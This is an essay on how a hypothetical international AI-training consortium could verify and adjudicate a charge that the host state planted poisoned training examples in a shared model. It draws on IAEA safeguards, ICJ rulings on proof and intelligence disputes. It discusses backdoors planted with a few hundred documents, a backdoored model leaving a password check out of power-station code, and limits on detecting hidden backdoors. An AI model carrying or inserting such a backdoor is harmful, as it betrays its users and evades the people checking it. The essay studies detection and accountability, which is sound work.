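Asking Iraq to explain the gaps was reasonable, since it knew most about its own weapons and had lied before. The gaps were also a good reason to keep inspecting. The mistake was to treat them as proof of weapons. As the anthrax shows, even deliberate concealment may hide something other than the alleged offense. One of B's engineers might delete access logs to hide that she had shared her password, and she would look just like a saboteur to the panel.

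### What could a consortium count?

The training record could include four accounts for the members to check routinely, without waiting for an accusation.

| Account | What should match | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The files members supplied, minus those that agreed filters removed, and the files used in training | A member may have supplied poisoned files |
| Computing time | The chip-hours available, and those B declares as training, testing, repairs or idle time | A small alteration may take too little time to notice |
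| Code changes | The differences between two versions of the training code, and the changes the members approved | A reviewer may misunderstand an approved change |
| Access | The logins to the system, and the named people who were working | An authorised person may misuse a login, or an outsider may steal one |

Computing time is the most like uranium, because B has a limited amount of it. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days provide 24 million chip-hours. Suppose B declares 20 million for the main training run, 2.5 million for tests, and 1.3 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours, or about 0.8%, unaccounted for. Crashed jobs and careless bookkeeping could easily explain the gap, but 200,000 chip-hours could also be more than enough to train a copy of the model on a few hundred poisoned examples.

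Nuclear accounting can tolerate some measurement error because a few grams of plutonium are not enough for a bomb. Tampering has no comparable "significant quantity", since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. Accounting for computing time might expose a secret second training run, but it would not expose Member A's 300 examples.

The data account can be far more precise. A file's hash either matches the declared one or it doesn't, so one undeclared file would stand out among billions. But someone could replace the model after training without affecting the data account, so the members would also have to check that the model they were using had the same hash as the last checkpoint B declared.

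Nobody could fully account for access if twelve engineers shared a login, as they do in A's case. A ban on shared accounts would burden B very little and make it much easier to identify a suspect. It would also protect the eleven engineers who had done nothing wrong.

INFCIRC/153 also requires a state to send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than a specified amount of nuclear material. B could have a similar duty to tell the other members as soon as it notices logs are missing. A disk failure that B reports the next morning is much easier to believe than one it first mentions after A accuses it.

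### What an honest host still cannot show

Even if every account balanced, B could not show that the model had no backdoor, since a host can plant one that no efficient test will find. B also could not show that its government had given no secret orders, or that nobody had prepared poisoned files on a computer outside the project. If the members copied paragraph 19, they could act whenever the panel was "not able to verify" that nobody had tampered, which would let them act against any host from the first day of training. In practice, they would act when they had some other reason to want B out.

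The duty should cover only what an honest host can do. B can keep the four accounts, report gaps promptly, explain them as well as it can and let the panel check. If it refuses, the members can hold the refusal against it without claiming to know what the records would have shown.

A gap by itself should count for much less, because honest hosts will have gaps too. Suppose an honest host has a 2% chance each month of losing some records for reasons it cannot document. Over a two-year project, the probability of at least one such loss is

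1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 0.38.

The 2% rate is hypothetical, but if it were accurate, a consortium that treated any unexplained gap as tampering would wrongly find more than a third of honest hosts guilty.

The members could still respond to a gap in ways that don't depend on B's guilt. They could stop using the model for sensitive work, rerun part of the training, or inspect B more often. If the gaps continued, they could move the next training run to another member's territory. Losing the role of host would hurt B even if it were innocent, so B should first have the chance to restore its accounts. If A wanted compensation for sabotage, it would have to prove the sabotage, and the gap would be only one piece of its evidence.

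The consortium should also announce the two findings separately, as the Board did in June 2025, so that people do not read "we could not verify B's records" as "B tampered with the model". A majority of the members might benefit from saying that they could not verify the records, so B should be able to take the first finding to an independent tribunal, even though a state that faces a paragraph 19 finding cannot.

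## How strong must the proof be before a state is held responsible?

If Member A asks the judges to find that Member B sabotaged the model, and not merely that B's records have gaps, the judges must decide how certain they need to be. The International Court of Justice has faced this question in cases about sea mines and genocide. It requires more certainty for graver charges, and it has often accepted that serious harm occurred but found too little proof of which state was responsible.

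### Mines in Albanian waters

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and found 22 more mines in Albanian waters. Britain then sued Albania.

Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. It suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, and a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen ships loading mines. In its 1949 judgment, the Court said that a charge this serious required more certainty, and it never determined who was responsible for the minefield.

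The judges asked instead whether Albania had known about it. They said a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, and that control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But a victim can rarely get direct evidence from a place another state controls, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

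Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired on British warships there in May 1946. The Court sent three naval experts, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, to the Albanian coast to find out whether Albania's lookouts could have missed the minelaying. The experts tested what an observer there could see at night and concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the operation. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, and held it responsible by 11 votes to 5.

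Britain also withheld evidence, citing naval secrecy when the Court asked for the ships' orders to help it decide whether their passage had been lawful. The judges drew no adverse inference from this. Based on what the ships had done, they found the passage lawful, though they condemned the later minesweeping.

On this reasoning, B's control of the data centre would not prove that it planted the 300 examples or even knew about them, but A could rely on circumstantial evidence. The forensic panel could repeat the naval experts' test by uploading 300 harmless files at night through the shared account. If B's monitoring system raised an alarm, B would have trouble explaining why nobody had noticed the original upload. If it didn't, the test would support B, because a few files among millions are much easier to miss than a ship laying mines close to shore.

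Albania lost even though nobody proved who laid the mines, because international law already required it to warn passing ships. A host would have a comparable duty to warn the other members of suspected tampering only if the founding agreement created one. A could then win compensation by proving that B knew of the suspected tampering and didn't warn them, even if nobody identified the culprit.

### A matching serial number

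Iran and Iraq both laid mines in the Persian Gulf during their war in the 1980s. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and four days later US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran took the United States to the ICJ in the *Oil Platforms* case. The United States said it had acted in self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had laid the mine.

The United States' best evidence was that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. Some of those known mines had been found the year before on the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian ship that US forces had caught laying mines. In 2003 the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

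The United States had also attacked platforms in October 1987, after a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag. It blamed Iran, which suggested that Iraq might have fired the missile. The Court said it did not have to decide who had fired it. The United States had not proved that Iran did, so its argument failed. Iran won no compensation either, because the Court found that the attacks had not interfered with the trade protected by the two countries' treaty.

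Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that the Court had never explained what standard of proof the United States had failed to meet. Her complaint was fair, because a government told that its evidence was highly suggestive but insufficient has little idea what else it should have brought.

A tampering case could easily produce similar evidence. Suppose the 300 examples closely resemble files that B's staff once wrote for a security exercise. The resemblance would connect the examples to B's data centre, just as the serial numbers connected the mines to Iran's stock. But anyone who could open the exercise folder, including the engineers seconded from Members C and D, could have copied the files. The panel would want to know who had opened the folder and when.

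### "Fully conclusive" proof and effective control

The ICJ was more explicit about its standard in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied this standard both to whether genocide had happened and to whether Serbia was responsible for it. For the charges that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to their seriousness.

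The criminal convictions over Srebrenica helped Bosnia prove to this standard that genocide had taken place, but Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had committed it. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons and had paid some of its officers. The Court still required proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or had "effective control" over the operation in which it took place, rather than general influence over the army.

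Bosnia had also asked for the full minutes of Yugoslav defence council meetings, which Serbia had partly blacked out on security grounds. The Court declined to order Serbia to produce them. It noted Bosnia's argument that the Court could draw its own conclusions from the gaps, but did not say that it had drawn any. As in the Corfu case, withholding evidence appears to have done the state's case little harm.

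If a private contractor employed the engineer who planted the examples, A would face the same problem as Bosnia. Even if B had paid the contractor, owned the building and set the work schedule, A would still have to prove that B's officials had ordered or controlled the tampering. A's case would be easier if the engineer worked for B's own computing agency, because a state is generally responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey orders. B could therefore be responsible for sabotage by a lone insider at the agency, even if B's government had not ordered it.

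### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's security forces carried out what they called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The Gambia brought a case to the International Court of Justice in 2019, and on 19 November 2026 the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court found that the violence killed at least 10,000 people, drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, and partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. The Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide, as Khaled Elmahmoud notes in *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

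#### The same standard, with different evidence

The Court reached this result without lowering its standard of proof. It dealt with the burden of proof in paragraph 79 and the standard in paragraph 80. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic describes most of the Court's discussion of evidence as a restatement of orthodox positions. Judge Hilary Charlesworth had urged a different approach, but the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence and said that the necessary certainty depends on how serious the allegation is. Milanovic thinks this standard is indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase he says the Court has avoided because of its association with criminal trials.

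Unlike Bosnia, The Gambia had no earlier criminal convictions to rely on. Much of its evidence came from two UN bodies. A fact-finding mission had investigated the violence using a low standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind.

According to Khan Khalid Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, Myanmar argued at the January 2026 hearings that the Court could not rely on the fact-finding mission at all, because the mission had applied a lower standard of proof than the Court's own. The Gambia replied that the evidence was incomplete because Myanmar had refused to cooperate, and that Myanmar was now trying to discredit it for being incomplete.

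Myanmar confuses the standard for a report with the standard for a verdict. Several pieces of evidence can together fully convince a judge, even if none is conclusive alone. In paragraphs 97 to 120, on outside fact-finders, the Court said that the mission's lower standard called for some caution. But it found the mission's methods rigorous and considered the mission more credible, on the whole, than similar sources it had used in earlier cases. It also gave the Mechanism's reports considerable weight.

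The judgment itself (ICJ, 2026) discusses Myanmar's non-cooperation separately, in paragraphs 128 to 131. About 150 paragraphs on the facts follow, many of them about particular villages, so The Gambia had given the judges a great deal to examine besides Myanmar's non-cooperation. Before the judgment, Adnan had recommended treating inferences from obstruction as one part of the evidence, together with witnesses, satellite images and documents from the time.

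The Court also ruled on each charge separately. According to Elmahmoud, it found that The Gambia had not shown that the living conditions Myanmar imposed could physically destroy a substantial part of the group, and so had not proved one of the kinds of genocidal act it alleged. By 14 votes to one, the judges rejected the charge that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide.

#### The only reasonable inference

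Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Governments seldom write that intent down, so the Court had to infer it from what Myanmar's forces did. Under the test it discussed in paragraphs 438 to 443, genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the conduct.

The judges considered how systematic and extensive the violence was, whether the forces had singled out the Rohingya, how they had treated women and children, and what had happened in the years before. Myanmar said it had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that the attacks had happened but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

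In *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, Green (2026) identifies the facts that he thinks ruled out explanations other than genocide. Soldiers systematically shot at people already fleeing. The authorities replaced Rohingya villages with permanent structures, including security bases, and encouraged other ethnic groups to settle on the land. A campaign against insurgents does not explain these acts, and Green argues that even a policy of expulsion would not explain them.

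Six judges disagreed about expulsion. They accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, says all the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army may want both to drive a population out and to destroy part of it. The judges differed on which inferences the evidence allowed. Klamberg thinks courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports a rival explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

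Adnan objects that the test favours the accused, because a government can nearly always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism, loss of control or mixed motives. The judgment shows that an accuser can overcome this advantage, though it took an enormous amount of evidence and the vote was still close. By contrast, Cohen and Shany (2026) complain in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

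Part of the disagreement comes from confusing separate issues. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, separates the standard of proof from the rule for drawing inferences, and both from whether intent means purpose or only knowledge. The drafters of a consortium agreement could change any of these without changing the others. For example, they might keep a high standard of proof for expulsion but let judges find it met without rejecting every rival explanation separately.

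### Accidents, insiders and orders

In A's case, the "only reasonable inference" test would be easy to pass on whether someone acted deliberately, because the 300 examples have no other reasonable explanation. Proving who did it would be very hard under the same test, since twelve engineers shared the account and any of them could reasonably have been responsible.

If the logs did identify an engineer, B would probably say that she had acted alone, out of a grudge against A. Following Klamberg's distinction, the judges should ask what evidence there is of a grudge, and then whether it rules out an order from B's intelligence service. A grudge might not rule one out, since intelligence services like to recruit people with grudges. But if A accuses B's government of giving an order, it still has to prove that there was one, not just that an order is compatible with a grudge.

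Adnan's objection therefore has more force for tampering than for genocide, because one resentful employee can easily upload 300 files but can't destroy 392 villages. Without an incriminating message or a witness, A could almost never show that a government's order was the only reasonable explanation. A repeated pattern would help, because a private grudge would be hard to believe if similar examples turned up in three datasets, loaded by different engineers in different months.

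A's task would be easier than The Gambia's in other respects. Tampering requires no particular motive, so A would not have to prove that anyone wanted to harm its electricity grid. The charge is also far less grave than genocide, so by the Court's reasoning judges could accept less certainty. And a consortium can require logs, signed datasets and copies kept abroad before anything goes wrong, while The Gambia depended on what investigators could collect after the killings.

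The Myanmar case was simpler in one respect, however, because the forces accused of the killings were Myanmar's own army and police. Once the judges were sure about the violence and the intent, they had little difficulty connecting both to the state. A case against a private contractor's employee would look more like Bosnia's.

### What three positive tests are worth

Judges who must be "fully convinced" still need to know how much a forensic test result should change their confidence. They can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, if they can estimate how common tampering is and how often the test is wrong.

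Suppose that 2% of models like this one contain tampering, and that a test catches 80% of the tampered models but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Nobody has established such rates for real audits, so these figures are invented. Among 10,000 models, 200 would be tampered with, and the test would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model really was tampered with is then

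160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 25%.

One positive result makes tampering about twelve times as likely as before, but the model is still probably clean. Many people would guess that the probability of tampering is 80% or 95%, because they forget how many clean models can set off false alarms.

Further tests can change this quickly. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of tampering divided by the probability of no tampering. If the tests are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely, each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

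| Positive results | Odds of tampering | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.02 | 2% |
| One | 0.33 | 25% |
| Two | 5.2 | 84% |
| Three | 84 | 99% |

Members A and B will argue about the 2% starting probability. If A thinks it should be 20% and B thinks it should be 0.2%, one positive test result raises A's estimate to 80% and B's to 3%, which are too far apart for a settlement. After three positive results, A's estimate is 99.9% and B's is 89%. Strong evidence makes the starting figure matter less, so the members would do better to pay for more tests than to argue about how trustworthy B seemed beforehand.

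#### When the tests share a flaw

The 99% depends heavily on the three tests' errors being independent. Suppose 2% of clean models have a harmless quirk, such as an unusual training setting, that sets off all three tests. Each test's overall false-alarm rate is still 5% if the other clean models set off each test independently about 3.1% of the time. A clean model then has slightly more than a 2% chance of failing all three, mostly because of the quirk. If all errors were independent, the chance would be 0.05^3, or about one in 8,000.

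A tampered model tests positive all three times with probability 0.8^3, or 51%. With these figures, the same calculation puts the probability of tampering at about 34% after three positive results, down from 38% after two. The third result helps B slightly because the quirk always triggers the test, while real tampering triggers it only 80% of the time.

Three laboratories that run the same scanner, or compare the model with the same reference models, could all make the same mistake. The panel should prefer methods that would fail for different reasons, such as searching the finished model, rerunning the disputed training steps and examining the access logs. It should also run the tests on clean models trained with B's ordinary settings. If those models also test positive, a positive result for the disputed model is weak evidence of tampering.

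A could also mislead the panel, perhaps without meaning to, by reporting only the tests that raised an alarm. If its engineers tested 20 topics and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would produce at least one alarm 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64. A should hand over every test it ran. The panel could then repeat the test about A's grid with new coding tasks, and the result would be much better evidence than the one that first caught A's attention.

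### How sure is sure enough?

A probability of 84% might be enough for one decision and far too low for another. The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, C_F the cost of acting if it is false, and C_M the cost of failing to act if it is true. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_F and doing nothing costs *p* × C_M. Acting is better when

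*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F,

which is the same as

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Here C_F arises only if the members act against an innocent state, whereas B would bear the cost used in the earlier calculation for preserving files whether or not it was guilty.

An unnecessary inquiry might do 1 unit of harm, mainly to B's time and privacy, while failing to investigate real tampering might do 9. The threshold for opening an inquiry is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Expelling an innocent member might do 19 units of harm, because it could destroy the consortium. Keeping a guilty one might do only 1 if the others have already taken away its access to the training computers. The threshold for expulsion is then 19 / (19 + 1), or 95%.

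The standard for compensation falls in between. Wrongly making B pay A $100 million costs B as much as wrongly denying A the payment would cost A. Because the two errors cost the same, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, which is the balance of probabilities.

One positive test, which puts the probability of tampering at 25%, would therefore justify only an inquiry. Three independent positive tests would raise the probability that somebody tampered with the model to 99%, but expulsion depends on the probability that B is responsible. If the judges think it 60% likely that B is answerable for whoever did it, that probability is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%, which would be enough for compensation but far too low for expulsion. To reach the 95% needed for expulsion, they would have to be about 96% sure of the link between the tampering and B.

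The members will also disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. A, which depends on the model for its electricity grid, may rate the harm of missing a saboteur far above 1, while B will worry about wrongful expulsion. They are most likely to agree before training starts, when no member knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

The formula also implies that graver charges don't always need stronger proof. A wrongful finding of sabotage does more harm than a wrongful finding of careless bookkeeping, which is a reason to demand more certainty. But missing real sabotage also does more harm than missing careless bookkeeping. If both harms rise tenfold, the threshold doesn't change. A higher standard makes sense only when the harm from a false finding grows faster than the harm from a missed one. That is probably the case for expulsion, but probably not for withdrawing a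 model that may leave the password check out of power-station software.

### Judges who don't use numbers

Lawyers have good reasons to distrust this kind of arithmetic. Nobody knows how often consortium members tamper with models, so the 2% is close to a guess, and a guess can look like a measurement once it is in a formula. The probability that a frightened engineer is telling the truth is also hard to estimate. Judges may give too much weight to evidence with an error rate and too little to the rest. In the 1990s England's Court of Appeal strongly disapproved when a defence expert taught a jury to apply Bayes' theorem in a rape case that rested on DNA.

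It may also be unfair to expel members whenever the probability of guilt passes 95%, because judges would knowingly accept that up to one expelled member in 20 might be innocent. A government could reasonably refuse to join on those terms.

But judges who are "fully convinced" are sometimes wrong, and without a percentage nobody can say how often they expect to be. Six of the 15 judges in the Myanmar case thought the majority had overlooked reasonable explanations, so even a very demanding verbal standard left much to individual judgement.

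The numbers are most useful before the verdict. The forensic panel could report how often its tests flag clean models and whether the tests are likely to err together, and leave the judges to assess the witnesses. The judges could try several starting probabilities to see whether the result changes. If three tests are persuasive only when the starting probability is above 20%, the judges should look for more evidence before ruling against B.

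The drafters could also use the relative harm of the two errors without asking judges to calculate anything. They might write that wrongly expelling one innocent member is as bad as failing to expel 19 guilty ones. A judge could understand that instruction without knowing Bayes' theorem, and five governments would find it harder to disagree about what it means than about what "convincing evidence" means.

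## Can an accusation rest on secret intelligence?

Member A may not want to show anyone its best evidence that Member B's government ordered the tampering. Suppose A has intercepted a message in which an officer of B's intelligence service tells the engineer to load the 300 examples. If A discloses the message, B will work out which phone A was reading and stop using it. If A heard about the order from an agent instead, disclosing it may lead B to arrest the agent. But if A keeps the message secret, B can't answer it, even if B might have been able to show that the officer was in hospital that day, that the message is a forgery, or that it referred to files the steering committee had approved.

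A's refusal to show its evidence is also hard to interpret. Suppose winning the case is worth 100 to A, the source is worth 40, and disclosing the message would raise A's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. By disclosing, A would gain 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average but lose the source, worth 40, so A keeps the message secret even though it is genuine. A government with no evidence can also announce that its proof is too sensitive to publish, and the other members cannot tell the two cases apart.

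### How the IAEA came to use intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed. Information supplied to the IAEA about where to look was decisive. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board in December 1991 that the agency would have been a "paper tiger" if it had relied on officials in Baghdad.

Maslov and Ustinov, Russian diplomats in Vienna writing in a personal capacity, describe Blix's proposal in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020). Blix wanted the Agency to examine information from any source, including national intelligence services. He accepted that governments might supply it for ulterior reasons, but thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake than trusting it. Two specialists reporting directly to him would receive the material and advise whether to use it, and the Agency could start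 by asking the accused state for an explanation.

Western governments supported Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew. Many developing countries objected that the Agency would become another Interpol, acting on tips from secret services and making their spying seem legitimate. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to obtain additional information but did not take up Blix's call. By May 1993 the Agency's staff were collecting such information anyway, and in 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that states with concerns about another's compliance should share them with the Agency.

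The Agency first described its procedures in 2014, after two years of questions from member states. It said that third-party information was a small part of what it used, and that its staff reviewed this information critically and checked it against everything else they had. Maslov and Ustinov complain that there are still no clear limits on how the staff may use such information.

### What Russia objects to

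In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents from Iran, and said the documents proved that Iran had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Israel gave them to the IAEA. That September Netanyahu complained to the UN General Assembly that the Agency had not asked Iran a single question about them. The Agency's head, Yukiya Amano, replied that it took no information at face value.

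In 2020 the Agency asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran, without mentioning the archive. Iran answered that papers fabricated by intelligence services gave the Agency no right to ask. In June the Board called on Iran to grant access, with Russia and China voting against. Iran let the inspectors in later that year, and their samples from both sites contained uranium particles.

Maslov and Ustinov accept that the Agency may analyse such information. They object that members have no trusted way to check how it does so, even though, by their account, almost all of the Board's findings of non-compliance were based on this kind of information. Russia has proposed that the Agency use third-party information to plan inspections, and especially to draw conclusions, only if its staff are ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. Western governments call this micromanagement.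 Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, accused Russia of trying to undermine the Agency's ability to evaluate all available information.

The claim about the Board's findings does not clearly distinguish a lead from proof. An earlier paper, *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford, 2012), gives a good example. In 2003 the Agency asked to inspect the Kalaye Electric Company, apparently because of intelligence from one or more member states. Iran said the Agency had no right to inspect, because no undeclared nuclear material had been present in the country. It delayed the visit while it renovated the building. The inspectors' samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. The Board could therefore make its finding without relying on the original intelligence.

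Russia's proposal makes sense when the Agency is drawing conclusions, since a state should not lose its case because of a document nobody will defend. It makes much less sense for planning inspections. If the Agency had had to explain in an open meeting why it wanted to see Kalaye, Iran would have had more time to renovate the site and perhaps a clue to who the source was.

### The Niger forgeries

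In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. A CIA chronology attached to a 2003 memo from the US Office of the Vice President, *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, gives most of the dates for what followed. In February 2002 the CIA noted that the story came only from that service and lacked crucial details.

On 9 October 2002 a journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents describing the sale. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The embassy sent them to the State Department, whose intelligence analysts doubted the deal and offered the CIA copies. The CIA did not press for them.

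The IAEA asked the United States for details on 6 January 2003. A week later the State Department's analysts warned the CIA that the documents might be forgeries. On 28 January President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The United States gave the IAEA copies of the documents on 4 February and said that it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims.

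The Agency took 27 days to expose them. It questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal. Iraq suggested that an official's visit to Niger in February 1999 might have started the story. The Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors also obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents. Outside experts agreed with the Agency's conclusion. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that one letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

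The American government had held the same documents for almost four months. The CIA did not receive a translation until 7 February, and the translation did not show the mistakes in format and grammar that revealed the originals as forgeries.

The IAEA gave the Americans its analysis on 3 March, and ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". Four days later, American analysts wrote in the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that they did not dispute this. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March. In July the White House conceded that the claim should not have been in Bush's speech, and a Senate committee later faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the documents sooner, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

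Exposing the forgery did not prove Iraq's innocence. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called the specific allegations unfounded, but added that this did not mean Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Similarly, if A's intercepted message turned out to be fake, the 300 examples would still be in the training data.

#### Two governments, one forgery

In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and that French officials believed it. This looked like independent confirmation, but in March 2003 the IAEA's lead investigator, Jacques Baute, explained that the French had based their assessment on the same documents.

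Reports from several governments are little stronger evidence than one report if they all rest on the same document, just as repeated forensic tests add little if they share a flaw. Member C's intelligence service might in good faith support Member A's accusation by repeating something A's own service had told it. The forensic panel should ask each government whether its information could share a source with another government's. A government can often answer that without naming the source.

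### Must a state publish its evidence of a cyber-attack?

Governments often accuse each other of cyber-attacks on the basis of intelligence they won't release, and the UN has discussed for years what the accuser owes the accused. Its most recent agreed text is *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025), the final report of a working group open to all member states, which adopted it by consensus in July 2025. A backdoored model would fall within its scope, since the report expresses concern about "harmful hidden functions" in products and about the security of data used to train AI systems.

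The 2025 report reaffirms the work of earlier groups of government experts. In 2015 the experts agreed that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts should be substantiated, and that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In their 2021 report to the United Nations, the experts asked a victim to consider an incident's technical details, scale and wider context, along with the results of consulting the accused, and to support its assessment with "substantiated facts". The 2025 report's section on international law adds nothing about how much evidence an accuser must have or who should see it.

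The United States holds that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to an attack, a position that Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, set out in 2016. Britain's attorney general took a similar position in 2018. Both are compatible with the experts' reports, because the norms on responsible behaviour are voluntary and a state can substantiate an accusation privately, for instance to its allies. The accused, however, may never learn what the evidence was. A state that wants a court to rule in its favour has much less freedom to withhold evidence, as the United States found when it could not prove to the ICJ that Iran had laid the mine.

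States are unlikely to agree on a binding rule soon. In the working group's last year, Iran and Pakistan still saw no consensus on attribution, according to *International law*, a chapter by Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) in a UN research institute's study of the group. Russia, China and several others wanted a new treaty, while a large group of states thought existing law was enough.

The discussion has moved to a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists meetings of the forum's thematic groups from 7 December. A consortium founded in the next few years would have to write its own rule on secret intelligence.

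### Using intelligence only as a lead

Under the simplest rule, intelligence could justify opening an inquiry but could not support a finding. A could tell the panel which night's logs to copy and which account to look at, and the case against B would then depend on what the logs contained. The test-ban treaty lets a state request an inspection based on information from its own satellites.

This is mostly fair to B, because B can see and answer all the evidence that counts. A reveals few secrets, although B would infer from a request for one particular night's logs that somebody had leaked information.

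A rule that intelligence may be used only for leads works less well for the claim that B's government ordered the tampering. Inspectors could sample the walls at Kalaye, but an order may leave no trace in the training record, and the intercepted message may be the only evidence of it that anyone outside B's government will ever have. If the rule were strict, A could prove the tampering, and perhaps name the engineer, but would almost always fail to prove state responsibility.

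### Letting cleared experts see it

The members could instead let a few experts with security clearance examine the message in private and report on its reliability. Blix's unit of two specialists would have done something like this. The founding agreement would have to permit this private review explicitly, because members familiar with WTO rules would expect a ban on private communications between judges and one side.

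Such experts could check whether the file's technical data were consistent, and whether A's service had altered the text or left out the messages before and after it. But the IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries partly by asking the accused about them and comparing them with genuine letters. Experts who could not speak to B might never learn that the officer was in hospital, or that "the grid files" was B's ordinary name for an approved exercise.

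British courts try to reduce this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of someone excluded from a secret hearing. They can challenge the evidence, but once they have read it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An advocate for B could ask the experts better questions than the experts would think of themselves, but would still have to guess how B would answer.

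### Giving the accused a summary

The European Union's courts have required more than this, in a case about an individual. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze on his assets because nobody had told him what the evidence against him was. The EU then sent him a short summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept his assets frozen. Kadi answered the allegations, and in July 2013 the Court ruled for him again. It found that most of the reasons were specific enough to answer, but that the EU had produced no evidence to support them against his denials.

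Under the 2013 judgment, the authority has to prove at least one sufficient reason for the freeze, and the accused does not have to disprove any. The authority may show the judges material that the accused cannot see, but the judges decide whether the secrecy is necessary. If they find it unnecessary and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they must ignore that material. If they find the secrecy necessary, they may accept a summary for the accused instead, and must then consider whether his inability to see the evidence makes it less convincing.

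In a tampering case, a summary that read only "B's intelligence service ordered this" would be useless to B. If it added that an officer of that service texted the engineer on the evening of 3 May to tell her to load the grid files, B could check the phone records and the officer's movements. But if only three people knew about the message, B could also work out who or what had revealed it. Unlike Kadi, B has a counter-intelligence service to help it do this, so the same amount of detail may put an accuser's sources at greater risk when the accused is a state.

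Even so, A may be willing to summarize a message that it would not show. With the earlier figures, suppose the summary raises A's chance of winning from 30% to 50% and has a one-in-four chance of exposing the source. A's expected gain is 20, and its expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10. The judges could help by letting A leave out any detail that B doesn't need for its answer, such as whether the information came from an agent or an intercept.

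### What a consortium could accept

| Rule | Cost in fairness to B | Cost in A's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence only opens an inquiry | Low: B sees all the evidence that counts | Low: the request may hint that A has a source |
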